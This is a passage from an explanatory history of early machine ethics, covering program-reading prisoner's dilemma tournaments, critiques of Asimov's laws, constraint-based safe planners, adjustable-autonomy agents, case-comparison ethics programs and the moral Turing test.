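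*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihaly Barasz and several colleagues, presents a less fragile method that uses proof instead of matching texts. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, a theorem by the logician Martin Löb removes the old regress. Löb showed that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Here S is the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so S would be true. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways.

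FairBot is close to Danielson's conditional cooperator because both cooperate with a program that always cooperates. PrudentBot, from the same paper, exploits unconditional cooperators but cooperates with FairBot and with itself, which is essentially what Danielson wanted the reciprocal cooperator to do. Better mathematics solved the stalemate but did not affect Gauthier's moral complaint.

### Fakes and the cost of looking

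Before Danielson, the philosopher Richmond Campbell had suggested another way out of the regress, in which players look for a visible feature that usually accompanies a cooperative disposition instead of examining the disposition itself. The philosopher Holly Smith objected that a cheat could display the feature and then defect. Biologists have considered the same weakness in genes that might make their carriers both conspicuous and kind to one another. A mutant that kept the conspicuous mark but lost the kindness would do better than those with both traits or neither. This trick would not work on Danielson's players because they read each other's principles directly.

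The philosopher Paul Viminitz, in *No Place to Hide*, replied that a player might seem transparent while concealing a treacherous part of its program. He thought Danielson could exclude this only by telling players in advance how much computing space their opponents had. MacDonald answered that a few lines of Prolog neither contain this information nor need it. The environment of Danielson's tournaments does not let a player show a false program. MacDonald also pointed out that Danielson's main claim was conditional: if agents were transparent, they could cooperate without getting into a loop.

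That is a good defence of the programs, but it makes the result less useful for people, who, as MacDonald says, nearly always have some way to hide their intentions. Outside a tournament, a company could also publish one version of its trading program and run another, so its partners would need someone to check that the published version is the one in use.

Inspection can also take time or money. If each inspection deducts k points, a conditional cooperator who inspects all four opponents in the table gets 7 − 4k, and a reciprocal cooperator gets 8 − 4k. The unconditional defector inspects nobody and still gets 6. The conditional cooperator loses its lead over the defector when k reaches 0.25, and the reciprocal cooperator does when k reaches 0.5.

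If checking other players lowers a player's payoff by even a small amount, k, cooperation can weaken even when nobody defects. In a society of conditional cooperators, a player who stops checking and always cooperates gets 2 per game, while the others get 2 − k. Others will be tempted to stop checking too, and once enough of them have, a defector can do well. Reciprocal cooperators would make it dangerous to stop checking, because they exploit players who trust others. This is perhaps the best practical argument for having some of them around, but the exploitation makes it an uncomfortable one.

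### Chicken

Danielson also had his robots play Chicken, a game that Philipps agreed was as important to law and morality as the prisoner's dilemma. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve, which counts as cooperating, loses face. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the best result for a driver is to defect while the other cooperates, but in Chicken the worst is for both to defect, because they crash. If the other driver is certain to go straight on, a selfish driver should swerve.

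Philipps gives a less reckless example. Two Dutch farmers live behind a dike that needs strengthening before a storm. If both work, the dike holds and neither loses much time. If only one works, the dike still holds, but he loses a lot of working time while his neighbour gets on with his own business. If neither works, both farms flood. We can assign payoffs of 2 each for sharing the work, 1 for working alone, 3 for leaving it to the neighbour, and 0 for a flood.

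Danielson reported that moral robots could do better than amoral ones in Chicken as well. The four principles from the earlier tournament show why, and also where they run into trouble:

| Player | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | **6** |
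| Unconditional defector | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **3** |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | **6** |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | **7** |

The defector now comes last because three of its four opponents refuse to give in, and every refusal ends in disaster. Refusing also lowers the opponents' own scores. If a reciprocal cooperator repaired the dike alone whenever its neighbour was certain to do nothing, it would get 1 instead of 0 from meeting the defector, and its total would rise to 8. The defector's total would rise from 3 to 6. Giving way therefore improves a player's score in the short run but rewards the defector for doing nothing.

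Philipps noticed that this more flexible player is a kind of bully, since it gives in to tough players and takes advantage of soft ones. It differs from Danielson's moral agent only in how it treats an unconditional defector. He argued that a player can secure cooperation with a credible promise in the prisoner's dilemma, but that a credible threat works better in Chicken. He concluded that fewer kinds of behaviour are both moral and rational in Chicken, so lawmakers may have more reason to intervene in similar situations. His conclusion is fair in the case of the dike, where a local law requiring both farmers to help would prevent the flood without relying on either farmer's principles.

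### Binmore, Skyrms and the turn to evolution

Binmore had suggested studying players who could read one another's programs, but he did not accept that ethics could make cooperation rational in a true prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is never an equilibrium, a result from which neither player could gain by changing only their own move. Critics who take this view say that the problem of achieving cooperation in the game has no solution, and that anyone who seems to have found one must have changed the game.

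Danielson changed the game by having designers choose programs, which then choose the moves. Cooperating is irrational in the original game, but choosing a mirror program can be an equilibrium in the larger one. This change is no objection to using his results to learn how to design agents, but it is an objection to using them to show that an ordinary selfish person, whose mind others cannot read, should cooperate with a stranger.

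Binmore also complained of a "tit-for-tat bubble", the popular belief that Axelrod's winner had solved the repeated game. A population that always defects is stable too. With 200 rounds and the payoffs above, a single tit-for-tat player gets 199 points against each defector, while the defectors get 200 from one another. Danielson came to accept the general point. In his encyclopedia article he wrote that infinitely many strategies are equilibria in the repeated game, so ethics has to select among many workable norms, which is harder than finding one best principle. He also acknowledged that his 1992 work had expected ethics to solve problems considered impossible in game theory, and that Binmore and the philosopher Brian Skyrms had since lowered that expectation.

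Skyrms showed that cooperation can spread without any inspection if players do not meet at random. Suppose that a player meets its own type with probability a, and otherwise meets someone chosen at random from the whole population. Let x be the share of unconditional cooperators, with everyone else defecting. The average payoffs are:

- **Cooperator:** 2a + 2(1 − a)x
- **Defector:** 1 + 2(1 − a)x

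The cooperator does better whenever a is greater than one half, however few cooperators there are. Relatives and neighbours often meet one another more than chance would predict, so this may explain some cooperation among animals and people who cannot read anyone's principles. Cooperation can therefore arise without Danielson's sophisticated players, and cooperating unconditionally need not be a disadvantage.

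Skyrms later drew attention to a different game, the stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best response to a partner who cooperates. Two hunters can catch a stag together, worth 4 to each, or either can catch a hare alone, worth 3. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Hunting the stag is the better choice if the partner is more than 75% likely to hunt it too. The hunters need to trust each other, but they have no temptation to cheat a partner who cooperates.

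Danielson's later work made more use of evolution. In *Modeling Rationality, Morality, and Evolution* (1998), he let players borrow parts of other successful strategies, whereas most earlier models had only let successful strategies multiply. Orr considered this an important improvement on Axelrod's attempt to do something similar.

An example from Philipps shows how such borrowing can produce a new principle. Each rule has two letters, the first for its response to a cooperator and the second for its response to a defector. An unconditional cooperator is CC and an unconditional defector is DD. Exchanging their second letters gives CD and DC. CD cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, which is Gauthier's rule. DC does the reverse and is the bully in the game of Chicken. Crossing these two again at the next level of complexity can produce Danielson's reciprocal rule. Philipps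 wanted people to judge the results by moral standards and breed the better ones, rather than select by scores alone.

Danielson (2002) compared different kinds of reciprocity in *Competition among cooperators*. He took up a conjecture by the economists Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan that many reciprocal strategies can survive evolution, but that fewer will survive when they compete with one another. There were already signs of this difficulty in the mirror programs, since players that are all willing to cooperate may still do badly if they disagree about whom to cooperate with.

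In his encyclopedia article, Danielson reports that simulations in this field commonly give more importance to reciprocity and fairness and less to altruism. He also concedes that a simulation's assumptions can be hard to find and criticise. His own tournaments are easier to check than most, because the payoffs and principles fit on a page. A reader can see that the reciprocal cooperator beats its rival only if the tournament includes an unconditional cooperator, and that a programmer chose to include one.

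Danielson compared such work to the chess computer Deep Blue, recognising that a program that plays well may still have little in common with a person. He therefore distinguished moral engineering from moral science, which has to test its models on people. His example was a study by the sociologist Peter Kollock in the 1998 volume. Kollock ran experiments to test whether people manage to cooperate by seeing a prisoner's dilemma as a game of trust, much like the stag hunt. Someone who sees it that way wants to cooperate with a partner who cooperates, and does not want to exploit one who would cooperate unconditionally.

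## Which ethical programs were specified or built before 2005?

Danielson's players only chose between two moves in a game. Other researchers built or specified programs for more ordinary tasks, such as managing computer files, rescheduling meetings and comparing dilemmas about telling the truth. The programs that acted on their own worked within limits people had set, such as never deleting a file that has no backup, while those that dealt with recognised moral problems left the decision to a person.

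### A conscience for Pinocchio

Gips said the first such system he had heard of was by Jack Adams-Webber, a psychologist, and Kenneth Ford, a computer scientist. They presented it at the 1991 workshop in Florida under the title "A Conscience for Pinocchio: A Computational Model of Ethical Cognition". Gips reported that they based it on work in "psychological ethics", but he did not describe the model, its inputs or its outputs.

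The subtitle suggests a different aim from Gips's own. Gips distinguished philosophers, who look for the principles of the best conduct, from psychologists and sociologists, who study how people actually behave and think. A psychological model succeeds if its judgments match people's, including their mistakes. If people excuse in a friend what they condemn in a stranger, an accurate model of ethical cognition will too. A robot that follows Gert's ten rules should not. Like McCulloch's chess machines, a robot that followed a psychological model would inherit people's faults.

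### Why Asimov's laws resist engineering

Clarke explained in 1993 and 1994 why engineers could not simply program Asimov's laws into a machine. He treated Asimov's stories as thought experiments about a design and looked for where the design fails.

Some of the failures come from ambiguous words. In one story, a robot ordered to pull a bar towards itself "firmly" bends the bar and ruins a control mechanism, because it is much stronger than a person. "Human" is a more dangerous word, because a robot's designers could define it by skin colour, height or accent, and the First Law would then protect nobody outside the definition. In another story, a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as "harm", so it tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth.

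A robot also needs judgment that the laws do not supply. In Asimov's first robot story, Robbie snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. He has to read the First Law as allowing a small harm to prevent a large one, although its wording includes no such exception. In later stories, robots may injure one person to save several, on the grounds that this saves more lives. But Clarke found the stories inconsistent about whether a robot should accept a likely minor injury to one person to avoid an unlikely but serious injury to another. He added that the probabilities in such a decision are usually estimates, so a robot would need judgment even to calculate the risks.

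A robot can also break the First Law without knowing it. In one of the novels, a person tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and tells another to serve the milk. The drinker dies, though neither robot knew it was helping to poison anyone. A character complains that the law forbids only harm a robot knows about.

Conflicts between the laws can deadlock a robot. In "Runaround", a robot has a weak order to approach a dangerous place and a strong tendency to protect itself, so it circles the place at the distance where the two are equal. Clarke concluded that a robot must be able to recognise such a deadlock and break it arbitrarily, for instance by moving a short distance in any direction and reassessing the situation. Even without a deadlock, a robot may take too long to act, because it can always collect more information first.

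Asimov repaired one gap himself in 1985, when he added a "Zeroth Law" that ranks above the other three and forbids a robot to harm humanity or to let it come to harm. Clarke then worked out which further rules the stories take for granted:

- **Meta-law:** a robot may not act unless the laws govern its actions.
- **Obeying other robots:** a robot must obey any robot placed in charge of it, unless a higher law forbids this. Human orders take priority.
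- **Protecting other robots:** a robot must protect the robot in charge of it, even at the cost of its own existence.
- **Duties:** a robot must do the job it was programmed for, unless a higher law forbids this.
- **Procreation law:** a robot may not help to design or make another robot unless the laws will govern the new one.

Each addition fills a gap but raises new questions. To follow the procreation law, for example, a robot that delivers screws to a robot factory would have to know whether this counts as helping to make robots. Clarke thought the meta-law might cause logical problems, because a robot would have to monitor its own compliance with its laws. He expected that any official attempt to write such laws would end in "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program.

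Clarke concluded that no set of rules can reliably constrain the behaviour of robots, but his evidence from Asimov's stories does not quite support this. Asimov needed the laws to go wrong to have a plot, and he could invent the circumstances in which they did. The stories do show that short English sentences about harm and humanity are unsuitable as a program. A rule that a saw must not run while its guard is open is much easier to apply, because a sensor can check the guard. Narrow rules like this might be reliable, if a programmer can break harm down into enough of them.

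### Harm as a change to stated conditions

In *The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)* (1994), the University of Washington computer scientists Weld and Etzioni tried to define harm in this narrower way. They argued that before releasing autonomous agents into the world, people need a credible method for making them obey the First Law, and that a computer must be able to carry it out in a reasonable time.

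"The First Law of Robotics (a call to softbots)" (1994) begins with two examples of machines that cause damage while following orders. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed, but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A "softbot", or software robot, is told to reduce disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up to tape.

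Weld and Etzioni settled for an agent that accepts any plan that achieves its goal and stays within certain limits. A utility function, which Good's principle of expected utility requires, would make the agent prefer plans that do less damage, but they objected that the agent would then have to find the *best* plan, and in the worst case examine every possible plan. They also considered having the agent prove that each action is harmless before taking it, but this would take too much computation.

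The stricter kind of limit is a *dont-disturb* constraint. It contains a condition C that the agent must not make false. Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and let Wⱼ be the state after the agent's jth action. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if:

whenever C is true in W₀, C is also true in Wⱼ, for every j from 1 to n

For the softbot, the condition is that f is on tape or f is a file, and the constraint applies separately to each file f. The agent may delete a file that is on tape, because the first half of the condition remains true, but it may not delete one that is not on tape, because that would make both halves false.

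The definition compares each later state with the starting state, so the agent is responsible only for new violations. Weld and Etzioni's example is a constraint that all of a user's files be protected from other readers. If one file is already readable when the agent receives its order, the agent does not have to protect that file but must not expose any others.

No list of dont-disturb constraints can contradict itself, because an agent that does nothing changes nothing and so satisfies them all. Asimov's First Law also forbids harm through inaction, so doing nothing can violate it, which is why it deadlocked in the dialysis case. Weld and Etzioni avoided this by leaving that clause out.

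### How the planner checks a plan

The agent chooses its actions with a planner, a program that starts from a goal and looks for actions that would achieve it. Each action has listed effects, and some actions have preconditions, which become new goals. Weld and Etzioni made the planner check each new action it considers by working out under what circumstances, if any, each of the action's effects would violate a constraint.

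Suppose the planner considers deleting paper.tex to free some space. This action makes it false that paper.tex is a file, so it violates the constraint exactly when paper.tex is not on tape. The planner then has four possible responses:

1. **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action has done no new damage and the planner can add it. This fails here because paper.tex still exists.
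2. **Confront.** Some effects occur only under a certain condition, and the planner can undertake to prevent that condition. Moving a file into a folder, for instance, may destroy another file there only if the two have the same name, so the planner can first make sure that no such file is in the folder. This also fails here, because deleting a file removes it under all conditions.
3. **Evade.** The planner can add a further goal that makes the effect harmless. Here it plans to copy paper.tex to tape before deleting it.
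4. **Refuse.** The planner rejects the action and looks for another way to reach its goal.

The softbot therefore has to back up the paper or leave it alone. If it has no tape and no other way to free enough space, it refuses the order, because dont-disturb constraints take priority over a user's commands.

The test itself takes little computation. The amount for each new action grows with e × c, where e is the number of the action's effects and c is the number of terms in the constraints. For example, an action with three effects needs about 60 comparisons if the constraints contain 20 terms. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves the planner fewer plans to consider, but the planner may have to look for much longer plans, or may search forever if no safe plan exists.

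### Cleaning up afterwards

A dont-disturb constraint that the road must stay clear would prevent the construction robot from filling a pothole, because the work blocks part of the road. Weld and Etzioni's weaker *restore* constraint requires only that a condition true at the start be true again when the agent has finished, unless the goal requires otherwise. Under this constraint, the robot may bring a steamroller onto the highway as long as it takes the steamroller away afterwards.

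The planner deals with these constraints in a second phase, after it has found a safe plan for the goal. It lists everything the plan would leave in disorder and adds a cleaning goal for each item. To print a compressed file, for example, it plans to uncompress the file, print it and compress it again. Cleaning can make a new mess, as when somebody wipes crumbs off a counter onto a clean floor, so the planner also checks the cleaning actions. If it cannot achieve a cleaning goal, it gives up that goal and goes on to the next.

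The agent therefore gives dont-disturb constraints the highest priority, followed by the user's goal and then restore constraints. Asimov also ranked safety above obedience, but he put the robot's survival third, where Weld and Etzioni put tidiness.

The second phase can fail even when a tidy plan exists. If two actions would achieve the goal and only one makes a permanent mess, the planner may choose the messy one in the first phase, before it considers tidiness. Weld and Etzioni wrote that this had not happened in the cases they investigated, and suggested that most actions on computers and in kitchens are easy to reverse. They gave no experimental results, so it is hard to know how often the problem would arise elsewhere.

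Cleaning goals also don't carry over from one order to the next, because the agent compares the world with how it was when the latest order arrived. If the agent abandons a cleaning goal and then receives a new order, the mess is part of the new starting state, and the agent has no further reason to remove it.

### What the definition leaves out

The agent has no concept of harm apart from the conditions somebody has listed. The tape constraint, for example, does not cover a file's contents. A softbot that could overwrite paper.tex with a blank page would free some space without violating the constraint, because paper.tex would still be a file. The constraint is also too strict in some cases, since it makes the softbot back up worthless temporary files before deleting them. A user can correct both faults by rewriting the condition, but has to notice them first.

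The constraints form a separate list that people can read and change. Clarke had worried that a machine's values would be scattered through its program, where nobody could easily replace them. Different users can also give the same agent different lists, which is one reason Weld and Etzioni preferred this method to engineering safe behaviour separately for each task.

They discussed several of the omissions themselves, including harm through inaction. They suggested that a constraint could name whose actions it covers, so that an agent might clean up after a user called Sam or stop him from deleting his own files. But without information about what Sam is trying to do or when he has finished, the agent might compress a file he is still reading. They expected people to find such an agent extremely annoying. It might also neglect useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent,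 a fault that Moor and LaChat found in Asimov's robots.

Weld and Etzioni's constraints also don't address waste. Some goals can't be achieved without using things up, as they illustrated with the eggs broken to make an omelette. They considered adding a constraint that an agent use as little of a resource as possible, but the agent might have to examine every plan to find the one that used the least. That would bring back the search for the best plan, which they had tried to avoid.

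The softbot also cannot weigh one harm against another. If deleting a single temporary file would prevent a crash that destroys a hundred important ones, the softbot must still refuse when it has no tape, because the crash is not its own action. Many people would accept this in a softbot but would be less likely to accept it in a machine that looks after patients.

The most restrictive omission is uncertainty. The method assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the starting state, that every action has completely predictable effects, and that nothing else changes the world. These assumptions are reasonable for a single user's files but not for a highway. Clarke described an Asimov story in which a robot without the inaction clause could drop a heavy weight towards a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then be free not to catch it. Weld and Etzioni's planner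 would detect the danger only if a programmer had listed the fall among the effects of letting go.

### Agents that learn

A planner can check its plan before it acts, but an agent that learns may change the plan afterwards. Diana Gordon, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, responded to the call to arms with a method for this case. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) represents a plan as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. A program called a model checker searches every state the agent could reach and reports whether the plan always satisfies a given property, such as never deleting a user's file. If it does not, the checker produces an example of how the plan could violate the property.

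Gordon's agents recheck their plans after every change they learn. This becomes slow when several agents work together, because each added agent multiplies the number of combined states. Her example has two planetary rovers with two states each and a lander with three, which gives 12 combinations. Ten agents with three states each would have 59,049.

She reduced the work in two ways. First, she proved that some kinds of learning cannot violate certain properties, so the agent does not need to check those properties again. For example, if no sequence of actions in a plan deletes a user's file, removing some of those sequences cannot create one that does. Second, for other kinds of learning, she wrote algorithms that check only the part of the plan that has changed. In her tests, one of these algorithms was up to half a billion times faster than checking everything again.

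That speed makes it more practical for an agent to check itself while working. But the guarantee applies only to the plan as modeled, and Gordon left repairing faulty plans to later research. Someone must still replace the First Law with properties that a program can test, as Weld and Etzioni did.

### Agents that are uncertain about people

Pynadath and Tambe (2002) also described their work in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* as a response to the call to arms. They presented it at a conference in 2001. Their agents had to deal with people, who are harder to predict than files.

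In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe testing their approach in the Electric Elves, a system that assisted a research group at the University of Southern California. Each person had a software agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a presentation and order lunch. It often lacked information about where its user was or what the user intended, and it could not keep interrupting the user to ask.

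An earlier version of Friday could either decide for itself or ask the user and wait for an answer. Scerri and colleagues report that this failed dramatically. If the user was out of reach, for example, everyone else would be left waiting for the meeting to start. The later version could plan a sequence of steps, such as asking the user, postponing the meeting if no answer came, and eventually deciding for itself.

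Friday used a Markov decision process to choose the sequence. This mathematical model lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action will lead to each new situation, and the benefits and drawbacks. A program can then calculate which action has the best expected result in every situation, counting later steps as well as the next one.

For example, Friday might calculate a 95 per cent chance that its user will miss a meeting. Cancelling the meeting causes no loss if Friday is right and a loss of 40 units if it is wrong, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 40 = 2 units. Interrupting the user to ask causes a loss of 3 units, so Friday cancels without asking. But if the visitors have flown in from abroad, the true loss from a wrong cancellation might be 100 units. The expected loss would then be 5 units, and Friday should have asked.

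Users sometimes wanted to be sure that Friday would leave a particular decision to them, and a good average result did not guarantee this. Pynadath and Tambe therefore introduced four types of safety constraint that forbid or require certain behaviour. A user could, for example, forbid Friday to cancel a meeting without permission. Pynadath and Tambe changed the standard algorithm so that it looks for the best policy among those that obey the constraints, and proved that the new algorithm is correct. The constraints protect the user even when Friday has the wrong figure for how bad a mistake would be.

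Such a constraint works because Friday controls whether it cancels a meeting. Guaranteeing results is much harder. If a tape drive silently fails once in 10,000 uses, Weld and Etzioni's softbot can never be certain that a backup exists. A strict reading of its constraint forbids it from ever deleting anything, and a looser one requires somebody to decide how much risk is acceptable. The hospital program with ranked goals faced the same problem.

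Constraints that *require* behaviour also make conflicts possible again. If a user requires Friday to answer every invitation within an hour and forbids it to answer without permission, Friday cannot obey both when the user is asleep. Doing nothing satisfied all of the softbot's constraints, but here it would break the one-hour rule.

The Electric Elves ran for over six months, and the agents made many thousands of decisions about whether to act or ask. Scerri and colleagues reported that these decisions were consistently sensible. This is better evidence than a worked example, although the developers were judging their own system in their own institute. Mistakes in most of these decisions would also have caused only inconvenience, so the results are little evidence of how the method would perform where mistakes injure people.

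### Programs that compare cases

Constraints of this kind work when people can state the condition in advance. No such condition settles whether a doctor should tell a frightened patient the truth, and people often think about that question by comparing it with other cases. LaChat had suggested in 1986 that a programmer could perhaps break this kind of reasoning down into steps. Kevin Ashley and Bruce McLaren, of the University of Pittsburgh, attempted this with Truth-Teller, a program they described in 1995. Ashley had already written a program that argued about legal cases by comparing them with precedents.

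Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. A person first describes each one in a form the program can use: who has to decide, who else is affected, how they are related, what the options are and what reasons support each. The program matches the reasons in one case with those in the other and looks for facts that make a reason stronger or weaker. It then prints the morally relevant similarities and differences in English.

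A patient might ask a doctor whether a tumour is malignant, and a customer might ask a shopkeeper whether the shop next door sells the same coat for less. An honest answer would help the patient make an important choice and the customer make a fair purchase. But the doctor has a professional duty to the patient and might stay silent out of kindness, while the shopkeeper would stay silent for profit. Comparing the cases helps a person see why a lie might be easier to excuse in one than in the other, but it does not establish whether the doctor or the shopkeeper should lie.

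Ashley and McLaren asked five professional ethicists to grade comparisons written by the program and by people on a scale from 1 to 10. The program's comparisons averaged a little over 6, and the people's averaged about 8. This is a respectable result, but a person had already done a large part of the moral judgment by identifying the reasons that mattered in each story and entering them into the program.

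McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, which he described in the journal Artificial Intelligence in 2003, used engineering cases. In the United States, the National Society of Professional Engineers has a board that publishes opinions on ethical questions. Each opinion explains which provisions of the society's code apply to the facts and often cites earlier cases.

The code's provisions are too general for a program to apply without further information. The code requires engineers to put public safety first and to keep their clients' affairs confidential. Suppose an engineer promises to keep a report on a building secret and then learns that the building's wiring is dangerous. The code does not specify how great the danger must be before the engineer should tell somebody. McLaren thought the board's past opinions could supply some of the missing meaning, because each one connects a provision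 to particular facts. For example, a reader can learn what "public safety" covers from the cases in which the board has invoked it.

A user of SIROCCO writes out the events of a new case in order, using a restricted vocabulary. The program looks for earlier cases with similar events in a similar order. It then suggests provisions and past cases that may be relevant, and leaves the user to decide what the engineer should do.

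McLaren tested SIROCCO by comparing its suggestions with the provisions and cases that the board itself had cited. It did better than both a program that searched the full text of the opinions and a version of itself without the information that connects provisions to facts. The second result supports McLaren's idea about where the provisions get their meaning. However, the test measures agreement with the board, so if SIROCCO found a relevant provision that the board had overlooked, the suggestion would count as an error.

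### Which programs chose what to do?

Weld and Etzioni's planner, Gordon's learning agents and Friday chose actions, though Friday sometimes left the choice to its user. Truth-Teller and SIROCCO only advised people, as the Andersons' first programs would. Adams-Webber and Ford's program modelled ethical thinking, and Gips did not mention it acting or giving advice.

This division arose because a program that acts needs a definite answer for every action it considers, and a condition such as "this file is on tape" provides one. An advisory program can list the reasons on both sides without deciding between them. A machine that acted on moral reasons would have had to weigh them as well as find them, which neither Truth-Teller nor SIROCCO attempted.

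## What did the 2000 paper on artificial moral agents argue?

In "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser argued that there are two obstacles to building a machine that acts morally. Philosophers disagree about what morality requires, and a computer may be unable to work out what any one theory requires in a particular case. Truth-Teller and SIROCCO had avoided both obstacles by leaving the decision to a person. The three were interested in machines that would decide for themselves, and they considered how to test whether such a machine was moral.

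In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) explains how the paper came about. A leading AI researcher had listed topics on which philosophers could help, including how to make a machine behave ethically. An AI journal had just invited Allen to write an article, so he took up the question. He was a philosopher of science and mind who had mostly worked on animal cognition, though he had also taken graduate courses in computer science. Since he was not an ethicist, he discussed his ideas with Varner, a colleague who was, and Varner agreed to be a co-author.

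Allen started with the technical question of whether a computer could compute an ethical theory such as Kant's or Bentham's. Gips had surveyed much the same theories in 1991, but he mainly asked what parts a robot would need to follow them, while Allen asked whether the calculation could be finished at all. The paper's title adapts that of *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics*, in which Kant asked whether metaphysics was possible before pursuing it further.

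The paper uses "artificial moral agent" to mean a robot or program designed to act as a moral agent would, whether or not it understands morality. Allen compares this use of "artificial" to the one in "artificial sweetener". An artificial sweetener does some of what sugar does without being sugar, and the word "artificial" also reminds people that somebody designed it.

### What is a good machine?

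Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) point out in *Why Machine Ethics?* that we usually judge a machine by the purposes of its designers and users. A good chess program wins games, and a good robotic vacuum cleaner cleans floors without much supervision. Engineers are good at building systems for well-specified tasks like these, but nobody has written a clear specification for moral behaviour.

Allen, Varner and Zinser traced part of the difficulty to the dispute between utilitarians and deontologists. They also described a deeper disagreement about what makes something a moral agent. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill wrote that someone who saves a drowning person does what is right, whether out of duty or in the hope of a reward. Kant held that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty. A lifeguard robot could meet Mill's standard by pulling swimmers out of the water, but to meet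 Kant's it would have to do so for the right reason. A robot with no reasons of its own could not do that.

In the interview, Allen plays down the disagreement about standards. Utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists all agree that it is wrong to stab a stranger on a train and that people we harm have some moral claim against us. Most machines that make harmful decisions cannot take the harm into account, so a builder could improve them without settling any philosophical dispute. This is a sensible place to start, but it gives a builder limited guidance because, as Allen admits, people disagree about what counts as harm and when it is acceptable to cause it.

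### The moral Turing test

Turing had proposed his test partly to avoid arguing about the meaning of "think". Allen, Varner and Zinser considered doing the same for morality with a *moral Turing test*, in which interrogators talk with a person and a machine only about moral questions. If they cannot pick out the machine more often than chance, the machine counts as a moral agent by this standard. The interrogators do not have to agree on an ethical theory, because they only have to guess which answers come from the machine.

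The result depends on the length of the test. In a test of ten questions, an interrogator who guesses will get about half the answers right, and will get eight or more right about 5 per cent of the time. Suppose the machine counts as detected only if the interrogator gets at least eight right. An interrogator who can tell the difference seven times out of ten will reach that score in only 38 per cent of tests. A machine that people can usually recognise would therefore pass a test this short more often than it failed.

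Allen and his co-authors had a different worry, that the test rewards machines for talking well. A Kantian might accept this, since Kant cared about an agent's reasons, but Mill would have cared about what the machine does. They therefore described a version in which the interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with every clue to the agent's identity removed. The machine fails if the interrogator identifies it at a rate above chance.

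A machine that always returned lost wallets would fail this version of the test, because people sometimes keep them and the interrogator could identify the machine by its better behavior. The paper therefore proposed a *comparative moral Turing test*, in which the interrogator judges whether one agent acted less morally than the other. The machine passes if the interrogator does not judge it to be the less moral agent.

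The comparative test fixes the problem of the wallets but brings back the disagreement that the original test was supposed to avoid. Suppose a nurse tells a dying man the truth about his illness, while a machine in the same position hides it to spare him distress. An interrogator who thinks lying is always wrong will rank the machine below the nurse, but a utilitarian may rank it above her, so whether the machine passes depends on the interrogator's moral theory.

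The standard may also be too low. If a human official takes a large bribe and a machine takes a small one, the machine passes. A stricter test could compare the machine only with people known for good conduct, but somebody would have to choose them, as Gips's engineer had to decide whether Mother Teresa was an expert on ethics.

Allen, Varner and Zinser doubted that it would be enough for machines to behave as well as people, because people often act immorally and we may not accept the same conduct from machines. One reason is that a program can make far more decisions than a person. A shop assistant who wrongly turns away one customer in a thousand may do so a few times a year, but a program with the same error rate that handles a million purchases a day will wrong a thousand people every day.

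### Can a computer add up all the consequences?

If copying people is not good enough, a builder might program an ethical theory instead. Allen's experience with a credit card could be used to test this approach. According to Allen, Wallach and Smit, he drove from Texas to California and did not use the card until he had almost reached the Pacific. The card company's computer detected an attempt to buy fuel nearly 2,000 miles from his home, with no purchases along the way, and flagged his account. Allen had to phone the company, where an employee listened to his story and removed the flag.

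That computer was looking for signs of fraud and had no ethical theory. Suppose a utilitarian program had to decide whether to approve the purchase or refuse it. It could add up the difference between the two choices, week by week:

D = d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + …

Here dₜ is everyone's total well-being in week t if the program approves the purchase, minus their total well-being in that week if it refuses. The program should approve when D is greater than 0.

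Allen, Varner and Zinser argued that the consequences of any action are essentially limitless, which would put utilitarianism beyond what a computer can calculate. For example, a program might have to decide whether to approve a customer's card payment for fuel. If the customer is a thief, approving the payment costs the company a tank of fuel and encourages him to try again. If he owns the card, refusing it may leave him stranded. He may miss a job interview, and somebody else may get the job, move to another city and start a family there. The program could stop counting consequences after a year, but those of the following year might reverse its answer. Allen later called this kind of problem a "computational black hole".

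A utilitarian could reply that effects fade. Suppose the difference in week t can never be larger than 32/2ᵗ in either direction. After five weeks, the remaining weeks together can change the total by at most 1. If the total has reached 3 by then, the program can stop and approve the purchase, because the total will stay above 0. This requires knowing how fast the effects fade, and some effects, such as those of a family that would not otherwise have existed, may not fade at all.

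A better reply is that the program should count only foreseeable effects. There is no reason to think that unknown families in the distant future will be better off if it approves the purchase than if it refuses, so it can leave them out. Most people reason this way, and it is probably good enough for a card company. But the calculation can still take too long, because thirty uncertain events with two possible outcomes each produce more than a billion possible futures, and the program has to answer while the customer waits at the pump.

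Many utilitarians would also say that their theory is meant as a standard for judging actions, not as a procedure for choosing them. On that view, the program could use a rule as the kind of shortcut Gips mentioned, such as messaging the owner before refusing a purchase. The engineers would have to find out which rule works best, but they could do that slowly, by trial, without making a customer wait.

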